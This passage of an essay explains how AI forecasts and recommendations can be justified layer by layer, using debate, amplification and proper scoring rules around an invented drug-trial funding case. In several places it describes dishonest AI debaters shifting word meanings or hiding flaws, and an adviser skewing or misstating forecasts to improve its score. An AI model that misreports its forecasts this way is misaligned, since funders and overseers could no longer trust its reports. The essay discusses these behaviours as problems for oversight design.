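# Justifying AI forecasts, estimates and judgements layer by layer when no proof exists

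## Claims that cannot be proved, and what it means to justify them in layers

Layered justification explains an answer so that a person who could not have produced it can still judge it. The explanation supports the answer with a few smaller claims, supports each of those with smaller claims, and so on until it reaches claims the person can judge directly. AI safety researchers became interested in such explanations because of a problem they call scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as giving AI systems accurate feedback when the human judges have limited skill and time.

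The method suits mathematics best, because mathematical answers have proofs made up of steps. Much of what people want from an AI adviser, such as forecasts or recommendations about how to spend money, cannot be proved, so the layers have to serve a different purpose.

### One recommendation, several kinds of claim

In an invented case, a health research funder asks an AI adviser how to spend its money. The adviser recommends a phase 3 trial of a drug, the large, late trial that regulators usually want before they approve a medicine. It gives the trial a 62% chance of success and calls it the best use of the money.

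Part of the adviser's case is a reading of published evidence, for instance that patients in the earlier, smaller trials did better on the drug than on placebo. The funder's staff, or anyone else, can check the papers and catch a misquotation. They may still disagree about how much a small trial counts and whether disappointing results went unpublished, because both questions require judgement.

The 62% is a forecast, so it can't be checked directly. The trial will succeed or fail in a few years, but neither result will show that 62% was wrong, because a trial with a 62% chance of success also has a 38% chance of failure. We can tell whether an adviser gives good probabilities only by scoring many of their forecasts together.

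"The best use of the money" is a judgement of worth that no later event will settle. It compares the trial with everything else the funder could have paid for, including projects nobody proposed, and it depends on how the funder weighs a large benefit to a few patients against a small benefit to many.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by what can provide the training feedback. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph. They class long-term prediction and the design of a transit system as "beyond human", because neither a program nor an unaided person can judge in reasonable time whether the answer was good. Buhl and colleagues more cautiously limit their proposal to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements. A funder who followed the same rule could ask about the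 evidence and probably about the 62%, but would have to decide alone whether the trial was worth paying for.

Unlike all of these, a mathematical claim can have a proof. If the premises are true and each step is valid, the conclusion is true, and nothing learned later can change that. The checker can therefore look at one step at a time. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. One AI system names the lemma that contains the first mistake, another defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference whose logical form the judge can check without knowing what all the words mean. Because the critic has to name the *first* mistake, it cannot switch to a new complaint when that one fails.

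Unlike a proof, the drug forecast can be overturned by new evidence. Even if every fact in the case for 62% is right and every step is sensible, one new safety report can bring the forecast down to 30%. An error in the case may also move the forecast by one point or by forty, whereas a single false step ruins a proof. The funder needs to know how much each part of the case affects the forecast, and checking the parts one by one will not show this.

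*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on work at the AI company OpenAI in late 2019, describes experiments with debates between people. The researchers were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, so they chose physics puzzles that needed fuzzier reasoning. They still wanted questions that the debaters could answer from understanding. A question about the odd behaviour of slinky springs caused trouble because video showed what happens, but nobody they asked could explain why. They did not expect debate to cope with explanations of the form "I don't know why this is the case but I have empirical evidence". This is a problem for forecasting, because a good part of the case for 62% is likely to be evidence of this kind, such as a record of how similar drugs have fared.

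### The layers

In the funder's case, the top claim is that the trial has a 62% chance of success. The next layer contains the sub-claims that the drug has a real effect, that the trial is big enough to detect it, and that side effects will not stop the trial early. The first of these splits into sub-claims about particular earlier studies. A sub-claim that nobody splits further, such as "this paper reports fewer relapses in the treated group", is a leaf. A judge, either a human or a model standing in for one, decides on each leaf directly.

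The tree also needs an aggregation rule, which turns the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim above. In a proof, the rule is that all the parts must hold. For a forecast, it may be a formula or somebody's judgement, and people can dispute it like everything else in the tree. A funder could accept every leaf and still reject the 62% because the adviser combined them badly.

### Amplification

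Iterated amplification, a training method proposed by Christiano and colleagues, uses such a tree to teach a model. A human faced with a question too hard to answer alone puts sub-questions to copies of the model, then uses their replies to write an answer. As long as the human and several copies together do better than one copy alone, the model can be trained on their joint answers, and the improved model gives better help in the next round. At first the model replies at random and the human does all the work, so the model learns to answer only easy questions. Later the human mostly coordinates. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the human chooses sub-questions and combines replies, and then generates the training examples.

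Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. The human, H, asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. H then splits the question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption, and splits construction into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. A question about a drug trial would split in much the same way. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining the answers takes value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable, and they hope that the model being trained, X, will learn these from H along with the facts. The split only has to help somewhat, even if it is inefficient or inelegant.

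The experiments provide little evidence on whether this hope is realistic. The model learned five kinds of puzzle, among them finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program took the human's place. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But each puzzle had an exact answer and an exact rule for combining the parts. Christiano and colleagues write that the results do not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

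Training also discards the tree of sub-questions. X ends up answering directly, perhaps by a method quite unlike H's. A funder who gets "62%" from such a model has no explanation for the number unless somebody also asks for the sub-questions and their answers.

### Debate

In the zero-sum debate game proposed by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case honesty should be the best strategy for two well-trained debaters. As with amplification, the game is mainly for training, and afterwards the system can answer without a debate.

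In a debate, the judge sees very little of the full case. Asked where to go on holiday, one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express service takes two weeks. They never discuss the beaches or the weather. The full justification for the right answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge follows only one path through it. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree because each debater had a strong incentive to choose its best line of argument. Barnes and colleagues made the single path an explicit rule after finding that dishonest debaters in free-form arguments kept changing the subject. Each round takes up one disputed claim from the round before, and whoever wins the last, very narrow round wins the debate.

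Counting primes shows why one path can be enough. Suppose a debater overstates the number of primes below a million. It must then give a count for each half of the range, and if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. The opponent points to that half, and the debater has to split it again. After about twenty halvings, they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a judge limited to polynomial-time computation (roughly, computation that stays manageable as the question grows). With such a judge, perfectly played debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a finished answer can settle only problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists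 believe is much smaller.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two players each committed to a digit, one of them truthfully, and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge program that saw nothing else. From six random pixels, the program named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the players, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. Neither player could fake a pixel, though, which limits how far the result applies to forecasts. Irving and colleagues remark that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, nobody can reveal the phase 3 result on the day the funder has to decide.

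The same paper lists further difficulties with uncertain claims. A debater needs to find only one flaw, which is why a single path through the tree of arguments can stand in for the whole tree. This puts an argument built on several weak pieces of evidence at a disadvantage, because an opponent can correctly point out that any one piece is weak. The paper suggests making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. To combine the evidence, one debater can summarise it and let the other challenge any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues are sure of this method only when the parts combine by something as simple as addition. Another difficulty is that when the outcome depends on chance, a dishonest debater can choose how each chance event turns out. It might describe a drug trial in which recruitment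 goes well, then few patients drop out, then the placebo group does no better than expected, and so on for thirty steps. No single step would look odd, but the whole sequence would be very improbable. In 2018 they left open how to run a debate about such a process.

In 2025, Buhl and colleagues kept the basic design, in which debaters narrow the dispute to one branch and humans judge only the final sub-problem. They explicitly assumed that the human verdicts are reliable enough and that neither debater can win with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw is too well hidden for either side to find.

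### Where the reasons stop

Philosophers have worried about chains of reasons since antiquity. If every belief needs a reason, and that reason needs another, the chain goes on for ever, loops back to its start, or stops at something people accept without a further reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes defenders of each option. Infinitists see no harm in an endless chain, coherentists hold that beliefs support one another as a web, and foundationalists accept stopping points. There is no fourth option, because any network of one-way links has a starting point, a loop or an endless path. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) contains a short proof of this, which does not depend on what "justifies" means.

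Layered justification takes the foundationalist option. An AI system's printed explanation is finite, so it has to stop or go in a circle, and it stops at the leaves. These leaves are not certain. Descartes seems to have wanted foundations that could not be wrong, but the standard reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that such beliefs, like "I exist", are too few to support much. The judge can check a leaf such as "This paper reports fewer relapses" with reasonable effort, but might still be mistaken.

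Well-supported leaves are not enough to justify a conclusion. The encyclopedia discusses a principle, which it calls controversial, that a person who believes something on the basis of evidence must be justified in believing the evidence and also in believing that the evidence makes the conclusion probable. A palm reader may measure the line on your hand perfectly and still not be justified in using it to predict when you will die. In the funder's tree, this second requirement means that the aggregation rule must be justified too.

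Probability softens the regress problem a little. *Fading Foundations* (2017) takes seriously the idea that good reasons are typically probabilistic, and defends a new solution to the regress on that basis. To see why this might matter, suppose a claim is 80% likely if its one sub-claim is true and 30% likely if it is false. Raising the sub-claim's probability by ten points then raises the claim's probability by only five. If the sub-claim depends on another sub-claim in the same way, a ten-point change at the bottom changes the top by two and a half. A mistake in the last link of a long, thin chain therefore has fairly little effect on the top claim, but mistakes in a wide tree matter more when all its leaves err in the same direction.

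### Two senses of "probabilistic", and what counts as success

People call a claim probabilistic in two different senses. In the first, the claim is about a definite fact, and the judge is uncertain whether it is true. For example, a judge may be 80% sure that the earlier trial's analysis left out the patients who dropped out, and could become nearly certain either way by reading the right document. In the second, the claim itself states a probability, as in "The trial has a 62% chance of success." One debater might defend 62% and the other 45%, and no document will show which number is correct. The judge can also be uncertain about the number, and think it fairly likely that the true chance is between 50% and 65%.

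The funder's 62% combines both kinds of uncertainty. The drug either works or it doesn't, even if nobody knows which. But which patients will enrol and how they will fare is not yet settled, and reading more about the drug won't remove that uncertainty.

*Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* (2013) makes a related distinction between two kinds of reasoning. The first goes from evidence to a conclusion that the evidence does not guarantee, so new evidence can overturn it. The second calculates some probabilities from others. If A has a probability of 90%, and "A is false or B is true" has a probability of 80%, then it follows mathematically that the probability of B is between 70% and 80%. A layered case for a probability of 62% will contain both kinds. The arithmetic in its upper layers may be correct while the step from clinical papers to the first probability remains a matter of judgement,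 so a judge with limited time should probably spend most of it on that step.

The funder can aim for a warranted credence, meaning a probability that a person gives to a claim and that the evidence and arguments presented support. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes a more demanding aim, which is to trace every answer that people rely on back to a setting in which a human fully understood why it is correct. A forecast can't meet that standard, because no one can know that 62% is correct. With a warranted credence, the funder can finish at 62%, watch the trial fail and still have judged well. The method would also have succeeded if the funder finished at 45% because the adviser's case turned out to be weak.

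*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) applies a similar standard. The judges in its debates gave probabilities instead of simply naming a winner, so they could report low confidence when a debate was confusing or impossible to decide. The paper argues that debate stays useful even when judges are unsure, as long as they avoid being confidently wrong in ways a debater could exploit. At worst, judges would side with a debater only when given positive proof, which would make debate somewhat less powerful. Debates about forecasts would lose nearly all their power under that rule, because a forecaster never has positive proof.

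Debaters will fall back on low confidence unless they have to justify it. Irving and colleagues would have judges reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it can also show that the ignorance is justified. "Nobody can know how a trial will turn out" is always true, and a debater that could win with it every time would be no use to the funder. The trainers would notice if that happened constantly, but they might well not notice a debater that admitted ignorance too seldom if its opponent could not win by pointing this out.

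## Stating the claim so that it can be argued and scored

No later result can count against an adviser who tells a funder that "the drug looks promising." Even if the trial fails, the drug may have looked promising at the time. Before anyone can score the claim, the adviser and the funder have to agree on what would count as success, by when, and whose report will decide this. Forecasters call these details resolution criteria.

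For the invented trial, the claim might become: "By 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2030, the trial team will have posted results in a public registry that show fewer relapses within twelve months on the drug than on placebo, with a p-value below 0.05." A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing. The adviser gives this claim a 62% probability.

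*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for an AI agent that vets questions for a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The agent checks that each question defines its key terms, that dates have a year and a time zone, that a threshold distinguishes "at least 50%" from "more than 50%", and that the source will give a clear answer. It also looks for technicalities. In the drug trial, for example, the team might run out of money and stop early, or change its main outcome measure halfway through. The funder should write a rule for each case beforehand, since afterwards each side will want the rule that suits it.

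Because the wording above includes a deadline, the 62% has to account for the chance that the results are late as well as the chance that the drug doesn't work. A funder who only cares about the drug should ask for its chance of success given that the trial reports on time. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) warns AI forecasters in its instructions that a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero, however good the reasoning. An excellent case that the drug reduces inflammation would score zero here, because the question is about relapses.

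### What to put to the judge

True-or-false claims suit the leaves of the tree. Higher up, a yes-or-no answer omits most of what the funder needs, because "the trial will succeed" gets a yes whether its probability is 55% or 95%.

Some claims are also hard to call true or false. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano use the old example "The King of France is bald", said when France has no king. They therefore had debaters argue over which of two answers to a question was better, so the judge never has to say whether any answer is true in an absolute sense. In each round, both debaters support their answers with sub-questions and answers of their own, and each may propose a different answer to the other's sub-questions. Under the earlier rules, Barnes and colleagues asked whether a claim with an objection attached was "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone, so a debater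 could already lose with a statement that was correct but useless.

A comparison also helps against a debater who says only true things that add up to a false impression. Barnes and Christiano added to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can argue about that question instead of looking for a false statement that isn't there. But the better of two answers may still be bad. If one debater says 62%, the other says 70% and the evidence supports 20%, the judge can correctly prefer 62% and leave the funder badly misinformed. The method relies on training to reward a debater for coming up with 20%.

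Stating a probability shows how sure the adviser is, and the funder can weigh 62% against the cost of the trial. It also lets two debaters disagree about how likely the claim is, not just whether it is true. But probabilities have to be scored with a careful method.

The funder's decision depends on a fourth kind of claim, conditional on an action, such as "if we pay for this trial, it has a 62% chance of success". Such claims are easy to misread. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) discusses forecasts of deaths from COVID-19 with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster might believe that mandates save lives and still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. Similarly, if the funder pays only for trials that a strict panel has approved, and those trials usually succeed, the reason may be the panel's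 selection more than the money. Karger and colleagues would ask forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and that everything else stays the same at first. They would then treat the difference between that forecast and a baseline forecast without the policy as the policy's effect.

### Why the closer number should not win

Suppose two debaters disagree about how likely the manufacturer is to deliver the drug on time. Given everything they know, the right credence is 98%. One debater says 98% and the other says 99.99%. If the drug arrives on time, 99.99% is closer to the outcome, so a judge who rewards the closer number will prefer the exaggerated answer in about 98 debates out of 100. The honest debater will soon learn to exaggerate too. Barnes and Christiano used this example to show why debates with probabilities need a different rule.

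An obvious scoring rule can reward exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers paying a weather forecaster in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, an adviser who thinks an event is 62% likely and says so can expect 0.62 × 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.38, or about 0.53, of the full payment. If the adviser says 100% instead, the expected share rises to 0.62. Anyone whose credence is above 50% does best by claiming certainty.

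A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. Under such a rule, a forecaster who believes that an event has probability p gets the highest expected score by reporting p, and a lower one by reporting anything else. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who believes p and reports x therefore expects

p ln(x) + (1 − p) ln(1 − x).

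The slope of this expression is p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x), which is zero only when x equals p, and that point is the maximum.

When the drug arrives on time, the rival scores ln(0.9999) and the honest debater ln(0.98), so the rival gains about 0.020. When it doesn't, the rival scores ln(0.0001) and the honest debater ln(0.02), so the rival loses about 5.30. On average, the rival loses 0.02 × 5.30 − 0.98 × 0.020, or about 0.086, per debate. Over 100 debates like this one, the rival would typically win 98 but finish about 8.6 points behind because of the two it lost.

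Barnes and Christiano adopted this kind of scoring. They call the measure KL distance (the average difference worked out above is named after Kullback and Leibler) and describe it informally as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other. In the case where the drug fails to arrive, the honest debater gave that outcome a probability 200 times higher than the rival did, and 5.30 is the logarithm of 200.

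The trainers must then make each debater's reward depend on the size of the two losses, so that debaters are rewarded for their expected score and not for the chance of having the higher score. If the trainers use the logarithmic scores only to declare the higher scorer the winner, the rival again wins 98% of the time and the repair achieves nothing.

People respond to this incentive too. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes football prediction tournaments in his mathematics department. When only first place wins a prize, a forecaster in second or third place near the end has a better chance of winning by making bolder predictions than they believe, because an honest forecast will probably leave them where they are. MacKay once led with a few games to go and made his forecasts more cautious to protect his lead. He recommends that players submit all their forecasts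 in advance, and that any bonus be proportional to the score. A bonus for passing a threshold would distort forecasts as a single prize does.

### The Brier score

The other common choice is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With a minus sign added so that higher is better, the adviser's 62% scores −0.14 if the trial succeeds and −0.38 if it fails. This rule is also proper, but it gives the 99.99% rival a much smaller penalty.

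| Rival's score minus honest debater's score | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| The drug arrives on time (98%) | +0.020 | +0.0004 |
| It does not (2%) | −5.30 | −0.039 |
| Average | −0.086 | −0.0004 |

The Brier score gives the same average penalty for being two percentage points off at 98% as at 50%. The logarithmic penalty is about a hundred times larger at 98% than at 50%, and it is infinite for a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens. MacKay compares that forecaster to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and has nothing left to bet. Trainers who use the logarithmic score would probably have to forbid forecasts of exactly 0% and 100%, because a single wrong one could outweigh all the other scores.

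*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that the logarithmic score also favours caution, ranking the less confident of two forecasts higher when both are equally far from the true probability. If the true probability is 90%, forecasts of 85% and 95% have equally worse expected Brier scores than a forecast of 90%, but under the logarithmic score the expected shortfall is almost twice as large for 95% as for 85%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests choosing between the two scores according to the task, and using the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. I expect most funders would want the logarithmic score for forecasts of a drug's safety.

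The choice of scoring rule can decide who wins a debate. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, points out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose the right credence is 98%, one debater says 99.99% and the other says 90%. On average, the Brier score favours 99.99% because it is closer to 98%. The logarithmic score favours 90%, whose average loss exceeds that of a 98% forecast by 0.051, compared with 0.086 for 99.99%. Du recommends including the logarithmic score in every evaluation, partly because it depends only on the probability given to what happened. With three or more possible outcomes, the Brier score also depends on how a forecaster divided the remaining probability. In an example of MacKay's, Brazil wins a match, and a forecaster who gave that result 50% gets a better Brier score than one who gave it 55%.

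The Brier score needs a further adjustment when a model chooses an answer as well as a probability. Without one, the model could give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence in it and score perfectly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tells its model that a wrong answer loses an extra point, whatever its stated confidence. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states q as its confidence, its expected score is q² − 1. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real confidence.

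### Words that change meaning during the argument

Resolution criteria fix the meaning of the top claim, but debaters introduce new terms at every level below it. A dishonest debater might argue that the drug works, and that if the drug works, the trial will succeed. When challenged on whether the drug works, it says it only meant that the drug lowers a marker in the blood, which is true. When challenged on whether the trial will then succeed, it says that "works" means preventing relapses. Each claim can be defended separately, but no single meaning of "works" supports both.

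Barnes and colleagues encountered a term with a shifting meaning in a debate about whether water would spill from a tub when air escaped from a floating iceberg. The dishonest debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice with its air bubble. Each debater had only 250 characters for an argument, which made the switch hard to explain to the judge. Simply punishing ambiguity wouldn't have worked, because honest debaters are ambiguous too.

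The proposed remedy is cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, such as "Does 'works' mean a lower blood marker or fewer relapses?" The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't pick the meaning that suits whichever half of the argument is now in dispute. If it consistently answers "a lower blood marker", the opponent attacks the step from there to a successful trial, and if it consistently answers "fewer relapses", the opponent attacks the evidence for that. If its answers vary, the opponent can ask several times and show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote.

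Barnes told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that she had first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but the list would have been impossibly long. Saved copies of a debater have much the same effect without the list. Human debaters can't be copied, so they had to settle for agreeing to replay a round when an answer changed. Barnes and colleagues also worried that a debater would be rewarded for being unpredictable to one copy of itself while coordinating with others, which might make training unstable.

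Sometimes the original question is itself ambiguous. Barnes and Christiano gave debaters a "question-definer", a person who could say what the question meant but saw neither the debate nor the right answer. The funder could appoint someone to decide in the same way what counts as a relapse. Writing the best case for the wrong answer before the debate starts would also help, since Barnes and colleagues didn't discover that several of their questions were underspecified until they tried this.

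Cross-examination doesn't deal with sub-claims whose probabilities depend on one another, which need a rule of their own when the debaters split the claim.

### Outcomes known only years later

A proper score requires a result, and the trial won't have one until 2030. The funder and anyone training the debaters need to know sooner than that which debater to reward. One solution is to score the forecast now, or fairly soon, against the judgement of somebody better informed.

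*ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasting, scores forecasts on unresolved questions from forecasting platforms by their squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. The justification is that crowd forecasts tend to move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. For the drug trial, the funder could score today's 62% in two years against the estimate of an independent panel that has seen the interim results.

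This gives forecasters an incentive to report their own credence only if they have no reason to think the panel will lean one way. To minimise the expected squared distance, a forecaster should report the average of what they expect the panel to say. If they believe 62% but expect the panel to be ten points too optimistic, they should report 72%. The panel must also form its view independently, or the debaters will be rewarded for persuading it.

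Karger and colleagues go further and score forecasts without later information. In reciprocal scoring, they divide forecasters with good records into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. They hope that the easiest way to predict what careful people will say is to work out the answer carefully. But forecasters can also agree without being careful. In their example, three people must forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century. If all three lazily answer zero, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone. This lazy outcome disappears if the others know that at least one of them will always do the work, and if everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

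Forecasters may also hold back something they know if they think the other group has missed it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss much. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. They propose anonymity to prevent friends in opposite groups from agreeing on answers. Matching answers would be harder to prevent with AI forecasters, since two copies of one model will probably share the same mistakes without communicating.

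In a test of the method, 1,284 people recruited online forecast things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases about four weeks ahead. Some competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, others competed for prizes based on how close they came to the forecasts of a panel of excellent forecasters, and a control group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the outcomes group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the control group. On a measure that used the whole range of each forecast, the panel group did somewhat worse than the outcomes group (−0.51 against −0.61).

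These results are encouraging, but the questions resolved within a month. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the participants were predicting a separate expert panel, which is not quite the same as two groups predicting each other, and that nobody knows how well the method works elsewhere. Also, only the five most accurate people won prizes, the kind of reward that MacKay warns against.

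### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, but an adviser's forecast often will. Suppose that if the adviser says 75%, the funder pays for a large trial, which has a 75% chance of success. If the adviser says 20%, the funder pays for a small trial, which has a 20% chance. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the expected Brier score is −0.19 for the first and −0.16 for the second, which is better because a 20% event is easier to predict than a 75% one. An adviser trained only on its score would do slightly better by saying 20%, even though this leads the funder to choose the trial that is less likely to succeed.

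The funder can reduce the problem by asking for two forecasts, the chance of success if it funds the large trial and the chance if it funds the small one. Neither forecast then changes the event it describes. But together they still affect which trial goes ahead, and only that trial will produce a result. The adviser could falsely give the large trial a 5% chance and lose no points if the funder then rejected it. To discourage this, the funder could score the forecast for the rejected trial against an independent panel's estimate, or occasionally choose between the trials by lottery so that every forecast has some chance of being tested.

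## Splitting the claim and recombining the estimates

The funder now has a claim that can be scored, but doesn't know why the adviser's estimate is 62% rather than 40%. To find out, the funder asks for the smaller estimates behind the number and the rule that combines them. Once the adviser has chosen how to split the claim, probability theory gives the exact rule. Most problems come from the choice of split and the smaller estimates.

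### Chains, scenarios and updates

Some outcomes need several things to go right. The trial team has to recruit enough patients, keep most of them for twelve months, supply the drug without a break, avoid a safety scare and post the results by the deadline. If we call these steps A₁ to A₅, the probability that they all happen is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

and so on up to A₅, where the vertical bar means "given". Each probability after the first is the chance of that step in a world where all the earlier steps have already happened. If the steps are independent, so that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the next, the adviser can multiply the plain probabilities. Five independent steps at 0.90 each give 0.59, and at 0.95 they give 0.77. Few judges could tell whether a group of hospitals has a 90% or a 95% chance of recruiting on time, but over five steps that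 difference is worth 18 points.

A set of scenarios works better when the forecast depends mostly on one unknown fact. The drug lowers a biomarker, a substance in the blood that doctors measure as a stand-in for the disease. Nobody knows whether the biomarker is valid, meaning that lowering it also prevents relapses. The adviser thinks it is valid with probability 0.8, and gives the trial a 0.75 chance of success if it is and 0.10 if it isn't. Then

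P(success) = P(valid) × P(success | valid) + P(not valid) × P(success | not valid)
= 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.62.

The same sum works for any number of scenarios, as long as no two of them can both be true and the list covers every possibility.

The funder can also use the formula to decide which estimate to question. Moving the 0.8 by 0.1 moves the answer by 0.065, because 0.75 and 0.10 are 0.65 apart. Moving the 0.75 by 0.1 moves the answer by 0.08, but moving the 0.10 by the same amount moves it by only 0.02, so a long argument about what happens if the biomarker is useless would probably waste everyone's time. Errors in the same direction add up, though. If all three estimates are 0.1 too high, the right answer is 0.455, more than 16 points below the adviser's. (Some debate protocols depend on how well a conclusion survives small errors like these, a property called stability.)

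A chain is a sum of scenarios in which every scenario but one has no chance of success. Suppose the adviser had argued that the biomarker must be valid and that the trial must then succeed. The estimate would have been 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.60, which leaves out the two percentage points for a drug that works in some other way. That omission hardly matters here, but if the drug had a 0.40 chance of success without a valid biomarker, the chain would still give 0.60 when the right answer was 0.68.

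The adviser also has to get the 0.8 from somewhere, most likely by starting with a general probability and adjusting it for the evidence. Bayes' rule does this most simply with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Then

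odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

If half of all such biomarkers turn out to be valid, the odds start at 1 to 1. Suppose two laboratory studies each got a result that is twice as likely if the biomarker is valid as if it isn't. Together they multiply the odds by four, to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8.

### Evidence counted twice

This multiplication is correct only if each likelihood ratio accounts for the evidence already used. If the two laboratories tested blood from the same patients, and the second study adds nothing to the first, the second study's ratio given the first is 1 instead of 2. The odds then stay at 2 to 1, the biomarker's probability drops from 0.80 to 0.67, and the trial's chance of success drops from 0.62 to 0.53. If both papers are accurate, a judge who reads them separately will find no error in either.

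The mistake grows with the number of studies. Three independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, turn even odds into 27 to 1, or 96%. If all three rest on the same data, the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. Real cases usually fall between these, because studies with different patients may still share a method or a sponsor. If the second study has a ratio of 1.5 given the first, and the third a ratio of 1.2 given both, the probability is 84%. The adviser has to estimate the 1.5 and the 1.2, because nobody can look them up, and the judge has to decide whether the estimates are fair. But the funder's staff can check whether the papers describe the same patients, so that question should be a separate leaf.

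Dependence causes a similar problem in debates. Suppose a rival says that an earlier trial is worthless because the treated group and the placebo group each lost more than 25 patients. The adviser knows that only 40 patients dropped out and that more than 25 of them came from one group, but doesn't know which. Judging the two claims separately, the adviser would give each a 50% chance of being true. Multiplying those estimates gives a 25% chance that the rival is right, even though the adviser knows that the claims can't both be true.

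Barnes and Christiano list this as a problem with their debate rules and fix it by conditioning. When one debater writes a series of questions, both debaters must answer each one assuming that the writer's own earlier answers were correct. The adviser now gives the first claim a probability of 50%, and the second a probability of 0% if the first is true. The product is correctly zero, and the adviser doesn't have to work out which claim is false.

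The later questions become harder to answer. By the eighth, a debater has to imagine a world in which seven of its opponent's claims are true, including some it believes are false. The judge may have to imagine the same world to settle the dispute. The rule also covers only questions written by the same debater, so connections between one debater's questions and the other's could still cause problems.

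### Missing branches and inflated ones

The scenario formula needs a complete list, and people are bad at noticing when a list is incomplete. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with branches for causes such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition system, and a final branch for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of breakdowns in the final branch. Another group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but the group put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

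A funder reading the adviser's case is in the same position as the second group. If the adviser lists three reasons why the trial might fail, the funder will probably give too little weight to a fourth, such as a competing drug that makes patients unwilling to enrol. Debate helps because the opponent has an incentive to point out a missing branch, though a branch that neither debater has thought of will still be missing.

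Splitting a category can also make it look bigger. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the probability that someone who died in the United States had died of natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When students instead gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages totaled 73%. Tversky and Koehler argue that people judge an event by its description, and that a more detailed description brings more reasons to mind.

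An adviser who wanted the trial to look risky could therefore list nine ways for it to fail and leave success as a single item. Each of the nine probabilities might look reasonable on its own. The funder can guard against this by requiring the adviser to split success as finely as failure and then make all the probabilities add up to 100%.

### The dispute over long chains

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied about 75%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that people should never estimate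 probabilities by multiplying stages.

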